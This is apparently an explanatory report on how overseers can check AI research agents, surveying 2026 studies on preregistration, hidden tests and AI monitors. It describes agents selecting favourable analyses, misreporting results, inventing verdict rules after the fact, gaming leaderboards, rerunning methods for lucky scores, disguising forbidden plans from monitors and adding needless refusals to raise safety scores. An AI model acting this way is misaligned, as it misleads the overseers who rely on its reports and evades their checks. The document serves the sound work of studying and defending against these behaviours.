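Peer Community in Registered Reports, a service that reviews plans independently of journals, also offers scheduled review. Authors set a date for submitting the plan, and the service arranges reviewers in advance.

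Even an hour's review is slow when the agent's study takes ten minutes. An overseer could let the agent explore without review and examine only the plan for the final test, or use another AI system as the first-stage reviewer. But an AI reviewer would also be reading the agent's argument for its design, so it should have specific things to check. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) recommends that journals and conferences encourage or require preregistration for such experiments. It suggests asking how many configurations the researchers tested and whether they specified the model and prompts in advance. The overseer can check the reported number of configurations against the list of runs.

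### What carries over to research agents

Acceptance in principle works on people because they want to publish. A research agent has no career to protect, so an offer to accept its null results may not change what it does. Whether it keeps trying analyses until one gives a positive result depends on its training and instructions. Developers could reward a null result from a sound plan as highly as a positive one during training, but an overseer who only uses the agent can't change how it was trained.

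An overseer has more control over access than a journal, which can't stop researchers from running an experiment before they submit the plan. A company overseeing an agent can withhold the test questions until it has approved the agent's plan, much as the Global Flourishing Study withholds its newest data from researchers who haven't submitted a plan. The agent could still practice on other questions, so the company would need to examine the design too.

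Committing to a decision rule in advance is the most useful part of registered reports to copy. In experiments on repeated readings by an AI auditor, Dong committed in advance to claiming a plateau only if the eighth reading raised the share of errors found by less than one percentage point. It raised the share by 1.93 points, so Dong reports diminishing returns but no plateau. Five of Dong's preregistered hypotheses failed under the rules set for them.

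The rule has to bind both the overseer and the agent. In the training-method example, the overseer could announce in advance that they will accept the claim if the retrained model gives at most 85 false answers to 500 new questions. Based on the earlier figures for this test, a pass would have a likelihood ratio of about 19.

Suppose the model gives 91 false answers, and the agent argues well that several of the questions were ambiguous. If the overseer excuses up to seven extra errors whenever the argument is good, and the agent can always supply a good argument, the limit is effectively 92. A model that hasn't improved would then pass about 20% of the time instead of 5%. The likelihood ratio falls to about 5, and a pass raises the overseer's belief from 30% to 68% instead of 89%. If the questions are ambiguous, the agent can submit a plan for a new test with clearer ones.

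## Experiments on how AI analysts choose and report their analyses

An AI agent often gets only a dataset and a question and chooses the analysis itself, rather than following a plan that an overseer approved in advance. To find out how much this choice matters, researchers have borrowed a design from human science in which many analysts work independently on the same question with the same data.

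Silberzahn and colleagues asked 29 teams of human analysts whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not. All the teams had the same data, so the disagreement came from their choices, such as which other facts about a player to adjust for.

Human projects like this are slow. One project on financial markets, with 164 teams, took an estimated 27 person-years. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, repeated its design with 150 AI agents for $1,558. Researchers can also run experiments on agents that would be impossible with people, because they can run the same model a hundred times and change one paragraph of its instructions. Identical agents still give different answers, since a language model chooses its words partly at random. Each agent needs a sealed workspace, because in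 Gao and Xiao's trial run without one, agents could read each other's reports.

### Five thousand analyses of three datasets

Bertran and colleagues used the referee data and two other datasets. One came from a randomised trial of AI assistance for programmers, and the agents tested whether the assistance made tasks take longer. The other was a long-running American election survey, which the agents used to test whether people who watch more television news hold policy views that fit their stated ideology more closely. The researchers told the agents exactly which quantity to estimate, so the agents couldn't disagree merely by measuring different things. The agents decided how to clean the data, what to adjust for and which statistical model to use.

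Four language models, two from Anthropic's Claude family and two from Alibaba's Qwen family, ran the analyses under five sets of instructions that the researchers call personas. The first was neutral, the second described the hypothesis as probably false, and the third described it as true. The fourth told the agent to search for the strongest defensible evidence in favour of the hypothesis. The fifth gave the same instruction more forcefully and told the agent not to mention this in its report.

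A separate AI auditor then read the complete log of each run and checked the report against it. This was necessary because in pilot runs some agents had confidently reported invented results, and others had recalled the published finding about referees instead of analysing the data. Of 4,946 runs, 3,303 (67%) passed the audit.

The share of runs that supported the hypothesis differed between the most sceptical persona and the most confirmation-seeking one by 34 percentage points on the television question and 66 on the programming question. Removing the runs that failed the audit narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Telling an agent that the hypothesis was true or false had a modest effect, and most of the difference came from telling it to search.

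The auditor caught many of these searches. It rejected 57% of runs under the most forceful persona, which ordered the agent to find support at any cost, and 23% under the neutral one. Neutral runs were therefore about 1.8 times as likely to pass (77% against 43%), so a pass was weak evidence that the agent had neutral instructions, even though the auditor could see every step the agent took. An overseer with only the report would have less information.

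The audit can't do much better than this because many of the analyses have nothing wrong with them. On the television question, estimates from runs that passed the audit ranged from negative to positive. A fair reviewer who received any one of those reports might find a standard method, sensible adjustments and working code, and would accept the analysis. The same reviewer might also accept a report with the opposite conclusion. Whoever chooses which report to send therefore decides the answer, and can do so without sending a flawed analysis.

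### Two ways to measure trading volume

Gao and Xiao's agents disagreed even though their instructions were neutral. The agents received ten years of trading records for a fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index, and had to say whether daily trading volume had changed. Ninety agents measured volume in dollars and found growth of about 6% a year. The other sixty counted shares and found a decline of about 5% a year. Both answers are correct, because the price of a share roughly doubled over the decade. The choice between dollars and shares accounts for 95% of the variation in the agents' estimates.

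When the instructions defined the measure precisely, the agents almost entirely agreed. All 150 found that the quoted bid-ask spread (the difference between the best buying and selling prices) had fallen, and their estimates were close together.

The agents' choice of method also depended on which model they ran. To measure market efficiency, 87% of the agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 used one statistic, and all 50 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 used another. No agent of either kind used relative changes, the most common approach among the human teams, though the wording of the task may have discouraged this. If ten copies of one model agree, an overseer may have learned only what that model usually does.

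The experiment went on for two more rounds. In the second, each agent received written criticism from two AI referees and could revise its work. In the third, it read the five reports that the referees had rated highest. The table gives the width of the middle half of the estimates, in percentage points per year:

| Question | First attempt | After AI peer review | After reading top reports |
|---|---|---|---|
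| Market efficiency | 2.43 | 2.69 | 5.68 |
| Quoted bid-ask spread | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| Realised bid-ask spread | 5.28 | 5.56 | 3.01 |
| Trading volume | 10.69 | 10.69 | 10.69 |
| Volatility | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.96 |
| Price impact of trades | 10.34 | 10.44 | 2.09 |

After peer review, 44% of estimates had moved by more than half a percentage point a year, but the estimates as a whole were no closer together. On the most disputed questions, about as many moved away from the middle as towards it.

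The top reports had a much larger effect, mostly because agents copied them. On price impact, four of the five reports used the same measure, and 58 of the 60 agents that had used the main alternative switched. On trading volume, the five reports did not all use the same measure. Of the 150 agents, 136 changed their measure, many from dollars to shares and many from shares to dollars, so the overall disagreement did not change. Gao and Xiao call this imitation without understanding, and point out that the later estimates are more alike than the first ones but no more correct. An overseer who wants to use agreement between agents as a check must first stop them from reading each other's work.

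### From a stated belief to a reported effect

A stated belief had only a modest effect in Bertran and colleagues' study, but a large one in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026). Miao and colleagues gave each agent a short paragraph stating a belief, then asked it to analyse the data rigorously. They never asked for a particular result.

One of their four questions was whether immigration reduces public support for the welfare state. Human teams had already analysed the same survey data. The effects reported by teams with opposing views on immigration differed by 0.028 on average, or 2.8 percentage points of welfare support for each one-point rise in the immigrant share of the population. The agents with opposing beliefs differed by 0.020, or 72% of the human gap before rounding. The researchers then shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years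 to break any real link with welfare attitudes. A gap of 0.008 remained, which can only have come from the agents' choices.

Each agent worked through ten rounds, fitting ten statistical models in each, and then chose one of the hundred to report. The logs show that agents with opposing beliefs got nearly identical results in the first round. The gap between them widened in later rounds, because each agent used its results from one round to decide what to try in the next, and it widened again when the agents chose which model to report.

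Two agents, for example, saw almost the same negative estimate early on. The one with anti-immigration views took it as evidence that immigration reduces support. The one with pro-immigration views suspected that differences between countries were distorting the estimate, and adjusted for them. The adjustment is defensible, and the agent gave a good reason for it. But an agent that looks for distortions only when it dislikes the result will end up with a biased answer, even if every adjustment it makes is defensible.

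Reviewers mostly could not tell. A different AI model passed 137 of the 160 final analyses (86%) as free of major errors, with similar rates for the two sides. People with doctoral-level training in statistics reviewed 40 of the analyses, three to each, and the majority of the three passed 31 (78%). The human reviewers often disagreed with one another, so that percentage is only a rough guide. More importantly, they saw a summary of the chosen model, about as detailed as a published paper's, and nothing about the other 99.

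### Similar estimates, opposite verdicts

In *AI Coding Agents Rival Human Methodological Diversity in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues also used the immigration question to compare two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. They ran each agent 20 times under three prompts. The first was neutral. The second included a stated belief that immigration strongly reduces support for social policy. The third included instructions to explore defensible approaches and select the results closest to that hypothesis. The table shows the number of runs in which the agent concluded that the data supported the hypothesis, and the average share of estimates per run that were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicts.

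| Agent and prompt | Runs concluding "support" | Significantly negative estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, neutral | 2 of 20 | 19% |
| Claude Code, stated belief | 5 of 20 | 19% |
| Claude Code, asked to select | 18 of 20 | 26% |
| Codex, neutral | 3 of 20 | 23% |
| Codex, stated belief | 4 of 20 | 27% |
| Codex, asked to select | 5 of 20 | 25% |

When Claude Code was asked to select, its supporting verdicts rose from two to eighteen, but its estimates changed so little that the difference could be due to chance. It had mostly changed how it drew conclusions from the estimates. Another version of the study, *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), separates producing the estimates (the design layer) from drawing a conclusion from them (the verdict layer).

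Claude Code rarely lowered its standard for a verdict openly, and more often left it out. Under the neutral prompt, 11 of its 20 plans contained a rule for the verdict, such as requiring four of six estimates to be negative and significant, and ten of the final conclusions quoted a rule from the plan. When the prompt asked for supporting results, eight plans contained a rule and only two conclusions quoted one. Of the twelve runs whose plans had no rule, at least ten found support. One run invented a rule after seeing the results, declaring support because 16 of 18 effects pointed in the right direction.

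The overseer can easily prevent this failure by fixing the rule in advance and applying it to the table of estimates, as with the limit of 85 false answers in the earlier example. The agent's concluding paragraph then has no influence on the verdict. Such a rule would not have helped with Miao and colleagues' agents, because the estimates themselves had already shifted.

The three studies that tested the effect of a stated belief seem to contradict one another. Miao and colleagues found large differences, Bertran and colleagues found modest ones, and Alizadeh and colleagues found none that they could distinguish from chance. This may be partly because Miao and colleagues compared two opposite beliefs, while Alizadeh and colleagues compared one belief with no belief, and 20 runs are too few to detect a small shift. The amount of searching also differed. Miao and colleagues required every agent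 to run a hundred models and measured the one it picked. Alizadeh and colleagues let the agents decide how many models to run and counted all of them, which would hide a bias in the final pick. If this is right, a stated belief biases the results when an agent runs many models but reports only a few. Nobody has yet tested this by varying only the amount of search.

Bertran and colleagues fixed the quantity being estimated, but that probably doesn't explain their smaller effect. When Miao and colleagues also tried fixing it, a similar gap remained.

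### What agents refuse and what they do anyway

Codex largely ignored a request to select favourable results. Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026) tested for this kind of resistance in *Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?*, using data with known null results. They varied the framing of the request over 640 sessions. The agents refused open requests to p-hack, and mild pressure moved their estimates only a little. But when a request presented the same search as a legitimate task, agents would carry it out and report inflated estimates. Miao and colleagues interpret both this study and Bertran and colleagues' as showing that explicit prompting can inflate estimates, while ordinary framing shifts them only modestly.

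An agent can only refuse a request that it recognises as improper. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave newer agents a request that few people would object to. They simulated a randomised trial of an employment programme with 2,000 participants, in which the programme had no effect on any outcome. They told the agents that a team needed "one compelling, defensible finding" for its next study, and encouraged them to explain their choice and discuss how exploratory the finding was.

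Of the four agents tested, GPT-6-Luna reported a significant effect most often, 98% of the time, compared with 88% for GPT-6.1-Sol and 54% for Claude Opus 5.5. The data contained nine outcomes, each measured twice. An analyst who tested all 18 measurements and reported the best result would find something significant about 60% of the time if the outcomes were independent. Luna must have tried many more analyses than that, presumably including subgroups and different adjustments.

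Simulated data might bring out unusual behaviour, so the researchers also took data from three published economics studies and either shuffled who had received the treatment or added an imaginary treatment. Luna found a significant effect in 97% of these datasets.

Statisticians usually correct for the number of tests. Some agents tried this on their own, but it didn't bring the error rate back to 5%, because an agent that has already looked at the data also chooses which tests to count. The agents' descriptions of their own conduct were also unreliable. On the immigration data, Luna explicitly tried to restrain its search, yet it was 2.4 times as likely to choose an analysis when the result was significant.

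In a small demonstration in *The era of the statisticAIn?*, Kucharski gave Claude Code a table of 100 imaginary people whose characteristics and habits were all random noise, and asked whether it contained any interesting patterns. The agent reported that better-educated people had fewer leisure activities (p = 0.019). When Kucharski asked whether this was robust given how many comparisons the agent had made, it corrected for about 25 tests and withdrew the finding.

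In a new session on the same data, the agent found other patterns and offered a reason for each. Women reported twice as many leisure activities as men, perhaps because they classify more things as leisure. Screen time went with less walking among the young and more among the old, perhaps because older people who use screens are more active generally. The leisure pattern had a p-value of 0.0001, which would survive a correction for 25 tests, so the question that exposed the education finding might not have exposed this one. Two sessions with one dataset can't show how often this happens, but they show why an overseer shouldn't treat a plausible mechanism as evidence for a finding, since the agent offered one for patterns that Kucharski knew to be noise.

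### Replaying the agent

An overseer can wipe an agent's memory and rerun it, which isn't possible with a human analyst. Gunsilius and colleagues use such reruns to measure how far the results influenced the choice of analysis.

After the agent has finished, the overseer draws many random subsamples of the data and runs the agent's final code on each. Some subsamples give a p-value at least as small as the one the agent reported. Call these favourable. The overseer then restarts the agent, with the original prompt and no memory, on subsamples of both kinds, and records how often it chooses the same analysis again. If it does so equally often on both, the result didn't drive the choice and the p-value can stand. Otherwise the overseer corrects it:

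corrected p-value = reported p-value × (chance of choosing the analysis on favourable data ÷ chance of choosing it overall)

Suppose the agent reports p = 0.01, and chooses the same analysis on 30% of favourable subsamples but only 3% of the others. If there were no effect, 1% of datasets would be favourable, so the agent would choose that analysis 0.01 × 30% + 0.99 × 3% = 3.27% of the time. The ratio of 30% to 3.27% is 9.2, and multiplying the reported p-value by this ratio gives a corrected value of 0.09, which is no longer significant. In the simulated trial, the typical ratio was 17 to 19.

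The next table shows how often Luna's results were significant before and after the correction. In the last two rows, the researchers had added a real effect on employment. The final column is for a test of employment specified in advance.

| Data | Agent's own p-value | After replay | Test fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated trial, no effect | 98% | 5% | 5% by design |
| Published studies, no effect | 97% | 6% | 5% by design |
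| Employment up 6.2 points | 100% | 49% | 79% |
| Employment up 9.6 points | 100% | 88% | 99% |

A significant result from this agent, taken at face value, has a likelihood ratio of 100/98, or about 1.02, which makes it even weaker evidence than the convincing report in the earlier example. After the correction, at a false-positive rate of 5%, the ratio is about 10 for the smaller effect and 18 for the larger.

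The correction took 240 to 640 replays for each analysis in the simulated trial, and it misses more real effects than a test fixed in advance. In 19 of 99 cases with no effect, the agent never chose its original analysis again, so the method had nothing to estimate and treated the result as not significant. The correction also relies on the agent to describe accurately which analysis it ran, an assumption that Gunsilius and colleagues call "trust your agent". It can't account for a person who rewords the request until the answer looks right.

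If the overseer can get new data, using them is a simpler check. The researchers took the programs the agents had written for the trials with a real effect on employment, ran them on fresh datasets with no effect, and found significant results only 4% to 6% of the time. The programs were sound as tests, but a problem arises when an agent picks a program because of the result it gives and then reports that same result.

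### Reporting the whole spread

Because agents can run many analyses quickly and with little effort, an overseer could ask for all of them. Bertran and colleagues recommend that any AI-generated analysis come with its exact prompts and the results of many alternative analyses. Statisticians call such a set of alternatives a multiverse analysis. Sorting the estimates from lowest to highest gives a specification curve, which shows whether the conclusion holds under most reasonable analytic choices or only a few.

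Miao and colleagues built one for the immigration question by giving agents pro, anti or neutral instructions. After review, 4,392 analyses remained, and the total cost was about $100. Roughly 71% of the estimates were negative, and the middle 95% ran from a strongly significant negative effect to a significant positive one. That range was 2.8 times as wide as the average analysis's own 95% confidence interval, so a reader of any single report would see much less than half of the uncertainty.

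They also propose the m-value, a measure of how unusual a reported result is among the analyses that someone could have reported. It is twice the share of those analyses with a result at least as extreme in the same direction. Of 897 analyses by human teams, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected if they were drawn at random from the agents' analyses. Among the human analyses with statistically significant results, 40% had an m-value below 0.05.

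A low m-value is only a reason to ask questions. An analysis can be unusual because someone searched for a particular result, or because it corrects a mistake that most of the others share. The curve shows how often agents tried something, which is little evidence of whether it was a good idea. Averaging is no better, since the mean of Gao and Xiao's estimates for trading volume would be growth of about 2% a year, which is wrong for both dollars and shares. *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science* (2026), a post on Andrew Gelman's blog, similarly asks what a reader should conclude from such an analysis and warns that much of the nuance could get lost.

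The spread of agents' analyses can also be too narrow, because agents share habits. Of the analytical decisions that human teams made on the immigration data, 32 never appeared in Alizadeh and colleagues' runs of either agent under the neutral prompt. The choices are also hard to catalogue. *ForkSCOPE* (2026), a method for mapping analysts' decisions, re-examined 207 of the referee analyses from Bertran and colleagues' study and extracted 1,120 decisions. A third of these fitted none of the 21 categories in the study's original scheme.

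The overseer should also commission the spread of alternative analyses from separate agents that have the data and the question but haven't seen the report. An agent that can choose one favourable analysis can also choose forty favourable alternatives to present with it. Bertran and colleagues instructed their confirmation-seeking personas to do roughly this with their robustness checks.

Used this way, the spread is most helpful for identifying the choices a plan must specify. Bertran and colleagues gave agents the written method of one human team from the referee study and let them fill in whatever it left open. The estimates clustered around the team's own, so the method evidently left little room for choice. If thirty agents disagreed about whether the new training method in the earlier example reduced false answers, depending on how they counted "I don't know", the overseer would know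 to specify a counting rule before the next test. If all thirty agreed, the overseer would know that the improvement doesn't depend on the scoring. Their agreement wouldn't show whether the 500 questions had leaked into the training data, though, because they would all be analysing the same saved answers.

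## Trials of frozen plans and hidden tests with AI research agents

To rule out a leak of this kind, an overseer needs results on data that the agents had no chance to fit. In 2026, several groups tested research agents on such data, and some also made the agents commit to a written plan before seeing any results. Two of the trials came from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, and both used the company's own models as the researchers.

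### Nine agents and a single score

The April 2026 trial used a problem called weak-to-strong supervision. A small, weak model labels training examples, often wrongly, and a larger model learns from those labels. The researcher's task is to make the larger model perform better than the small one. Safety researchers study this because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

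Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, chose the problem partly because they could measure success with one number, the share of the performance gap recovered:

share recovered = (student's performance − teacher's performance) ÷ (best performance − teacher's performance)

The best performance is the larger model's score when it learns from correct labels. If the teacher gets 60% of answers right and the best performance is 80%, a student that gets 75% right has recovered 0.75 of the gap.

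Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods on a chat dataset, where the model predicts which of two replies people prefer. Their best result was 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, 800 agent-hours in total, and reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000.

The agents could not see the correct labels, but they could send predictions to a separate server for scoring as often as they liked. As Wen and colleagues acknowledge, this made the test set essentially a validation set, which researchers use to choose between methods. The 0.97 is therefore the best score from a long search on the same questions.

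Agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. Some used accidental patterns in the data that revealed the right answers, some repeated runs and kept the best score, and some used the returned scores to learn about the test. The researchers had not predicted these methods, and when they patched the environment, the agents found others. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the company's summary of the study, reports that the team detected and disqualified these entries.

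Limiting submissions suppressed gaming only when the limit was very strict, such as ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. Under any practical limit, the agents chose their submissions more carefully and gamed the score in the same ways. The reusable holdout described earlier might work better against such agents because it restricts how much they learn from each query.

### From chat replies to other data

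To find out how much of the 0.97 was specific to the chat data, the researchers applied two of the agents' best methods to mathematics and coding problems. They could adjust the methods' settings for the new data but not the methods themselves.

| Test | Best method | Second method |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Coding | 0.47 | Worse than no improvement |

The best method recovered only about half as much of the gap on coding as on chat replies, though this was still twice the human baseline. The second method relied heavily on the larger model's first guesses, which were much less accurate for code. An overseer who had seen only the mathematics results would have had no reason to expect this.

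The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but according to the technical report, it had recovered 0.78 of the gap on the chat data. The trial therefore doesn't show how the method that recovered 0.97 of the gap would have done. Wen and colleagues suspect that their way of extracting the model's preferences was too crude, and they tried no other.

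Each dataset in this study had an extra test split from a different source or level of difficulty, which should have exposed methods that relied on quirks of the training data. It didn't for mathematics and coding, because the same accidental patterns appeared in both splits. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend using several datasets during the search and testing the resulting methods on entirely new ones.

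### Ten alignment failures and 1,601 methods

The second study, from August 2026, put more safeguards around the agents. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner picked ten ways models misbehave, including deception, flattery, revealing private information and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each one, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours looking for a training method that would reduce it in a small open model. In total, the agents proposed 1,601 methods.

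Before training, the agent had to write a short paper giving its method's motivation, related work, training objective, data and settings, but no results. The system froze this paper under a permanent identifier and published the same text when the score arrived, so the agent couldn't invent a rationale to fit the result. Five agents could still write 150 rationales for one problem, one of which would be likely to accompany a lucky score. But the shared leaderboard listed every scored method, so the overseer could count the attempts.

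Two AI monitors then checked the method. One read the code for rule violations, such as training on benchmark questions or copying answers from a stronger model. The other compared the code with the paper, and rejected the method if the two differed materially or the paper omitted something needed to reproduce the run. The second check guards against sensible descriptions of code that does something else, to the extent that an AI can notice the mismatch.

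Approval applied only to the exact code that the monitors had read. If the agent edited a line, the code needed a new approval, and the evaluator did not score unapproved code. Without this rule, an agent could have shown the monitors one program and run another.

The test data was stored under a separate user account on the computer, and the agents' account had no permission to read it. Agents submitted a trained model and received only overall scores. In April they had submitted lists of predictions, which are much easier to adjust question by question.

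For each failure, the agents could see their scores on three to five benchmarks (standard tests) but received no scores on another, held-out benchmark. After the search, the researchers chose the leading method with the best held-out score, so the held-out benchmark was no longer an untouched test of that method. For that they kept a further test, an audit with a tool called Petri, in which one AI invents conversations designed to provoke the bad behaviour and an AI judge rates how badly the model behaves on a scale of 1 to 10. In the ten main runs, the researchers didn't use this audit to choose anything, so its scores don't have the upward bias that comes from picking the highest scorer.

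### What the hidden tests found

For all ten failures, the top-ranked method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. If the methods did nothing and each had an even chance of beating it, all ten would do so about one time in a thousand. In the audit, the chosen methods beat the untrained model for almost every failure and conversation length. They also kept their gains on the held-out benchmark when the researchers applied them to models up to 4.7 times as large.

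Some of the held-out benchmarks came from the same sources as the ones the agents had optimised for. For power seeking, the agents worked on a set of text-based games, and the held-out test used other games from the same collection. For privacy, the held-out test was another part of a benchmark that the agents already had scores on. Given the April results, these two tests are weaker evidence than the tests from a new source.

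Chen and colleagues also tested how much protection the variety of benchmarks gave. They had one team of agents optimise for a single benchmark for hidden instructions. The team's winning method closed 70.9% of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. On two other benchmarks for the same failure, it closed 2.0% and −11.9% of the gap, where the negative figure means the model got worse.

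They repeated this on a larger scale with jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model comply with a harmful request. Three teams of eight agents each optimised a different benchmark. The typical agent's best method closed 69%, 24% and 79% of the distance on its own team's benchmark. When the researchers ran each team's winner on three refusal measures from the other benchmarks, the average change was close to zero for every team. An overseer who looked only at the score on the benchmark each team was given would have accepted three methods that mostly didn't work elsewhere.

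The audit also showed how little the top of the leaderboard meant. For two failures, Chen and colleagues audited methods from different ranks, with lower scores being safer:

| Method audited | Deception | Hidden instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom of the leaderboard | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| A tenth of the way up | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

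The middling methods were about as safe as the winners, so the leaderboard helped identify bad methods but hardly distinguished decent ones from the best. Four methods for each of two failures are too few to show whether safety really stops improving past the middle of the leaderboard. Still, the result agrees with the earlier calculation that the method with the best of many noisy scores looks better than it is. Chen and colleagues make the same point about their comparison with human researchers. The agents' best methods beat the best ideas from 28 people, but each was the best of about 150 scored methods, and the people couldn't revise their ideas after a first result.

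A hidden test can also be too small to support a claim. The evaluator rejected any method that significantly damaged the model's general abilities, measured by knowledge questions, arithmetic and instruction-following. All ten reported methods passed. But the instruction-following test had only 200 prompts, so a score had to drop by more than roughly 11 to 13 points before the evaluator would reject a method. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Ten drops out of ten are as unlikely by chance as ten gains out of ten, so together the results suggest that the methods did impair instruction-following. Chen and colleagues describe the check as ruling out a collapse rather than certifying that nothing changed.

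Another version of the study has a more cautious title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). A failure is "well-characterized" if people have already built benchmarks for it, and tasks without measurable outcomes have no such benchmarks.

### When the audit becomes the target

Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment closer to how a company might use such agents. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. The best of the more than 50 solutions it tested reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released after its full training.

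In this experiment the agent was optimising for the Petri audit, so the audit couldn't serve as the untouched final test, as it had in the ten main runs. The 65% is the best of many scores on the test that guided the search, much like the 0.97 in April.

In two runs of a week each on larger open models, the agents could have scored much higher by making the model refuse more requests, including harmless ones. A limit on these added refusals blocked most of the methods that did this. On the larger of the two models, the winning method met the limit by 0.001 points on a 10-point scale, well within measurement error. When agents submit hundreds of candidates, the winner will often be one that only just passes, and some of those will have passed by luck. An overseer can allow for this by measuring the winner again on new conversations before accepting it.

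### Hoping for a lucky run

After the searches, an AI monitor read the full log of every method, including the agents' written reasoning, and another AI reviewed the suspicious cases. They flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%) as cheating. In 26 of these, the agent had rerun the same method to get a higher score from noise. Ten involved training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and eight involved attempts to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. Some cases fell into more than one category.

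Only one flagged method reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky repeat of a method that already worked. No flagged method became a reported result.

The safeguards before scoring might not stop an agent from rerunning a method, because the paper is accurate, the code matches it, the approval is still valid and the agent hasn't seen any test data. People might not call this cheating, since repeating an experiment is usually good practice. It becomes a problem when the leaderboard keeps the highest score. Averaging all the runs of a method would remove the incentive to rerun it for a higher score and give the overseer a better estimate of its performance.

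The 2.4% includes only what the monitor caught, so the true rate could be higher. Chen and colleagues point out that the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. A more determined agent might tamper with scores or hide its selection of runs.

Telling agents the rules doesn't ensure that they follow them. *PostTrainBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can train language models by themselves, found that all its agents showed strong awareness of the rule against training on test data. One of them, GPT-5.1 Codex Max, still gamed one benchmark for three of the four models it was training.

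### Which safeguards did the work?

Chen and colleagues didn't remove the safeguards one at a time, so we can't tell from their study whether the frozen papers improved anything, or whether separating the test data would have been enough without the monitors. They did remove the forum where agents shared results, the literature review and internet access to see how each affected the search. Even those results are only suggestive, since each condition had one run and repeat runs differed by more than the conditions did.

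*CONFIRM* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of individual checks in brain imaging. An agent turns a question, such as whether a brain region is smaller in people with Alzheimer's disease, into a plan that fixes the comparison, the datasets, the adjustments and the number of tests. Before reading any outcome data, the system locks the plan and computes a hash, a digital fingerprint that would change if anyone altered the plan. Ordinary code then runs the analysis and applies five pass-or-fail checks. The result must survive correction for every test tried, the analysis must account for differences between scanners or hospital sites and have adequate statistical power, at least 60% of alternative analyses must agree, and the effect must appear again in separate data.

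The agent writes a summary, but its wording does not affect the verdict. Software compares the numbers in the draft with the analysis record and discards any that differ.

Wei and colleagues tested this on 150 claims with deliberate flaws. Rival systems, including AI judges and fixed rules, accepted 23% to 38% of them, while the full set of checks accepted none. Most of the rivals' errors involved groups scanned at different sites, where a difference between scanners can be mistaken for a difference between brains. The AI judges accepted these claims even though they had the figures that showed the problem.

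The researchers designed the flaws to violate the same requirements that the checks enforce, which makes the perfect score less impressive. A fairer test used 70 claims that experts had labelled as supported or unsupported by published research. The full set of checks accepted 41% of the supported claims and 11% of the unsupported ones, a likelihood ratio of about 4. An AI judge with the same evidence also accepted 41% of the supported claims, but 21% of the unsupported ones, a ratio of about 2. Only 19 claims were unsupported, so the difference between 11% and 21% is two claims.

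Removing the check for site and scanner differences raised acceptance of the deliberately flawed claims by 24 percentage points. Removing the requirement to repeat the effect in separate data raised acceptance of the claims without published support by 26 points, or about five of the 19. The two checks caught different errors, so a study with only one kind of test claim would not have shown the value of both.

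The full checks were strict enough that they also withheld 59% of the claims that published research supported. Of these withheld claims, 87% failed to replicate in the separate dataset, so either the published claims are less solid than they appear or the dataset was unsuitable for detecting them. When a claim failed, the agent could propose revised analyses, and the system counted each one as an additional test. Even when the agent knew exactly which check had failed, it found a revision that passed for only 11% of the withheld claims. Of the revisions tested on further hidden data, only 17% found support there.

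### Registering a study before the model exists

Researchers also use language models as measuring instruments, for example to mark answers as false, sort survey responses into categories or estimate calories from a food diary. A researcher who dislikes the result can reword the instructions, change the settings and measure again. A dated plan offers little protection against this, because the model was available before the date and the researcher may already have tried all these variations in private.

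*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes preregistering a study to run on a model that hasn't been released yet. The researcher settles the procedure on current models, then registers the exact instructions, settings and analysis, along with a rule for which future models qualify. The confirmatory study runs on the first qualifying model released after registration.

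This prevents the researcher from tuning instructions to the next model, because nobody can run it yet. The researcher can still tune them to today's models and hope the next one responds the same way, but how often that works has to be tested.

Thomas and colleagues measured it on two tasks where there was no real effect to find. In one, models judged whether 100 peer reviews from 2020, before public chatbots, were written by AI. In the other, models compared food diaries from 100 pairs of consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories, though neither day was lower on average. They tried 11 sets of instructions and settings on 20 models from four companies. They counted a result as false if a model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or picked the second day at least 53% of the time.

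| Task | False results followed by another model | Disappeared on the next model | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 23 | 17 (73.9%) | 54% to 88% |
| Food diaries | 44 | 32 (72.7%) | 58% to 84% |

They also followed their own protocol, registering the experiment in March 2026 and waiting for the next eligible model, Grok 4.20. Seven of the configurations had produced a false result on the previous model, and six of those seven did not produce one on Grok.

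These figures need a baseline, since many configurations gave no false result to begin with. On the diary task, 24% of all valid results were false, by a count from the paper's tables. A configuration that had given a false result with one model gave one with the next model 27% of the time, hardly more often than a configuration picked at random, so the researcher's tuning had little effect on the next model. Tuning had more effect on the review task, where 26% of the false results carried over, compared with 12% for a random configuration.

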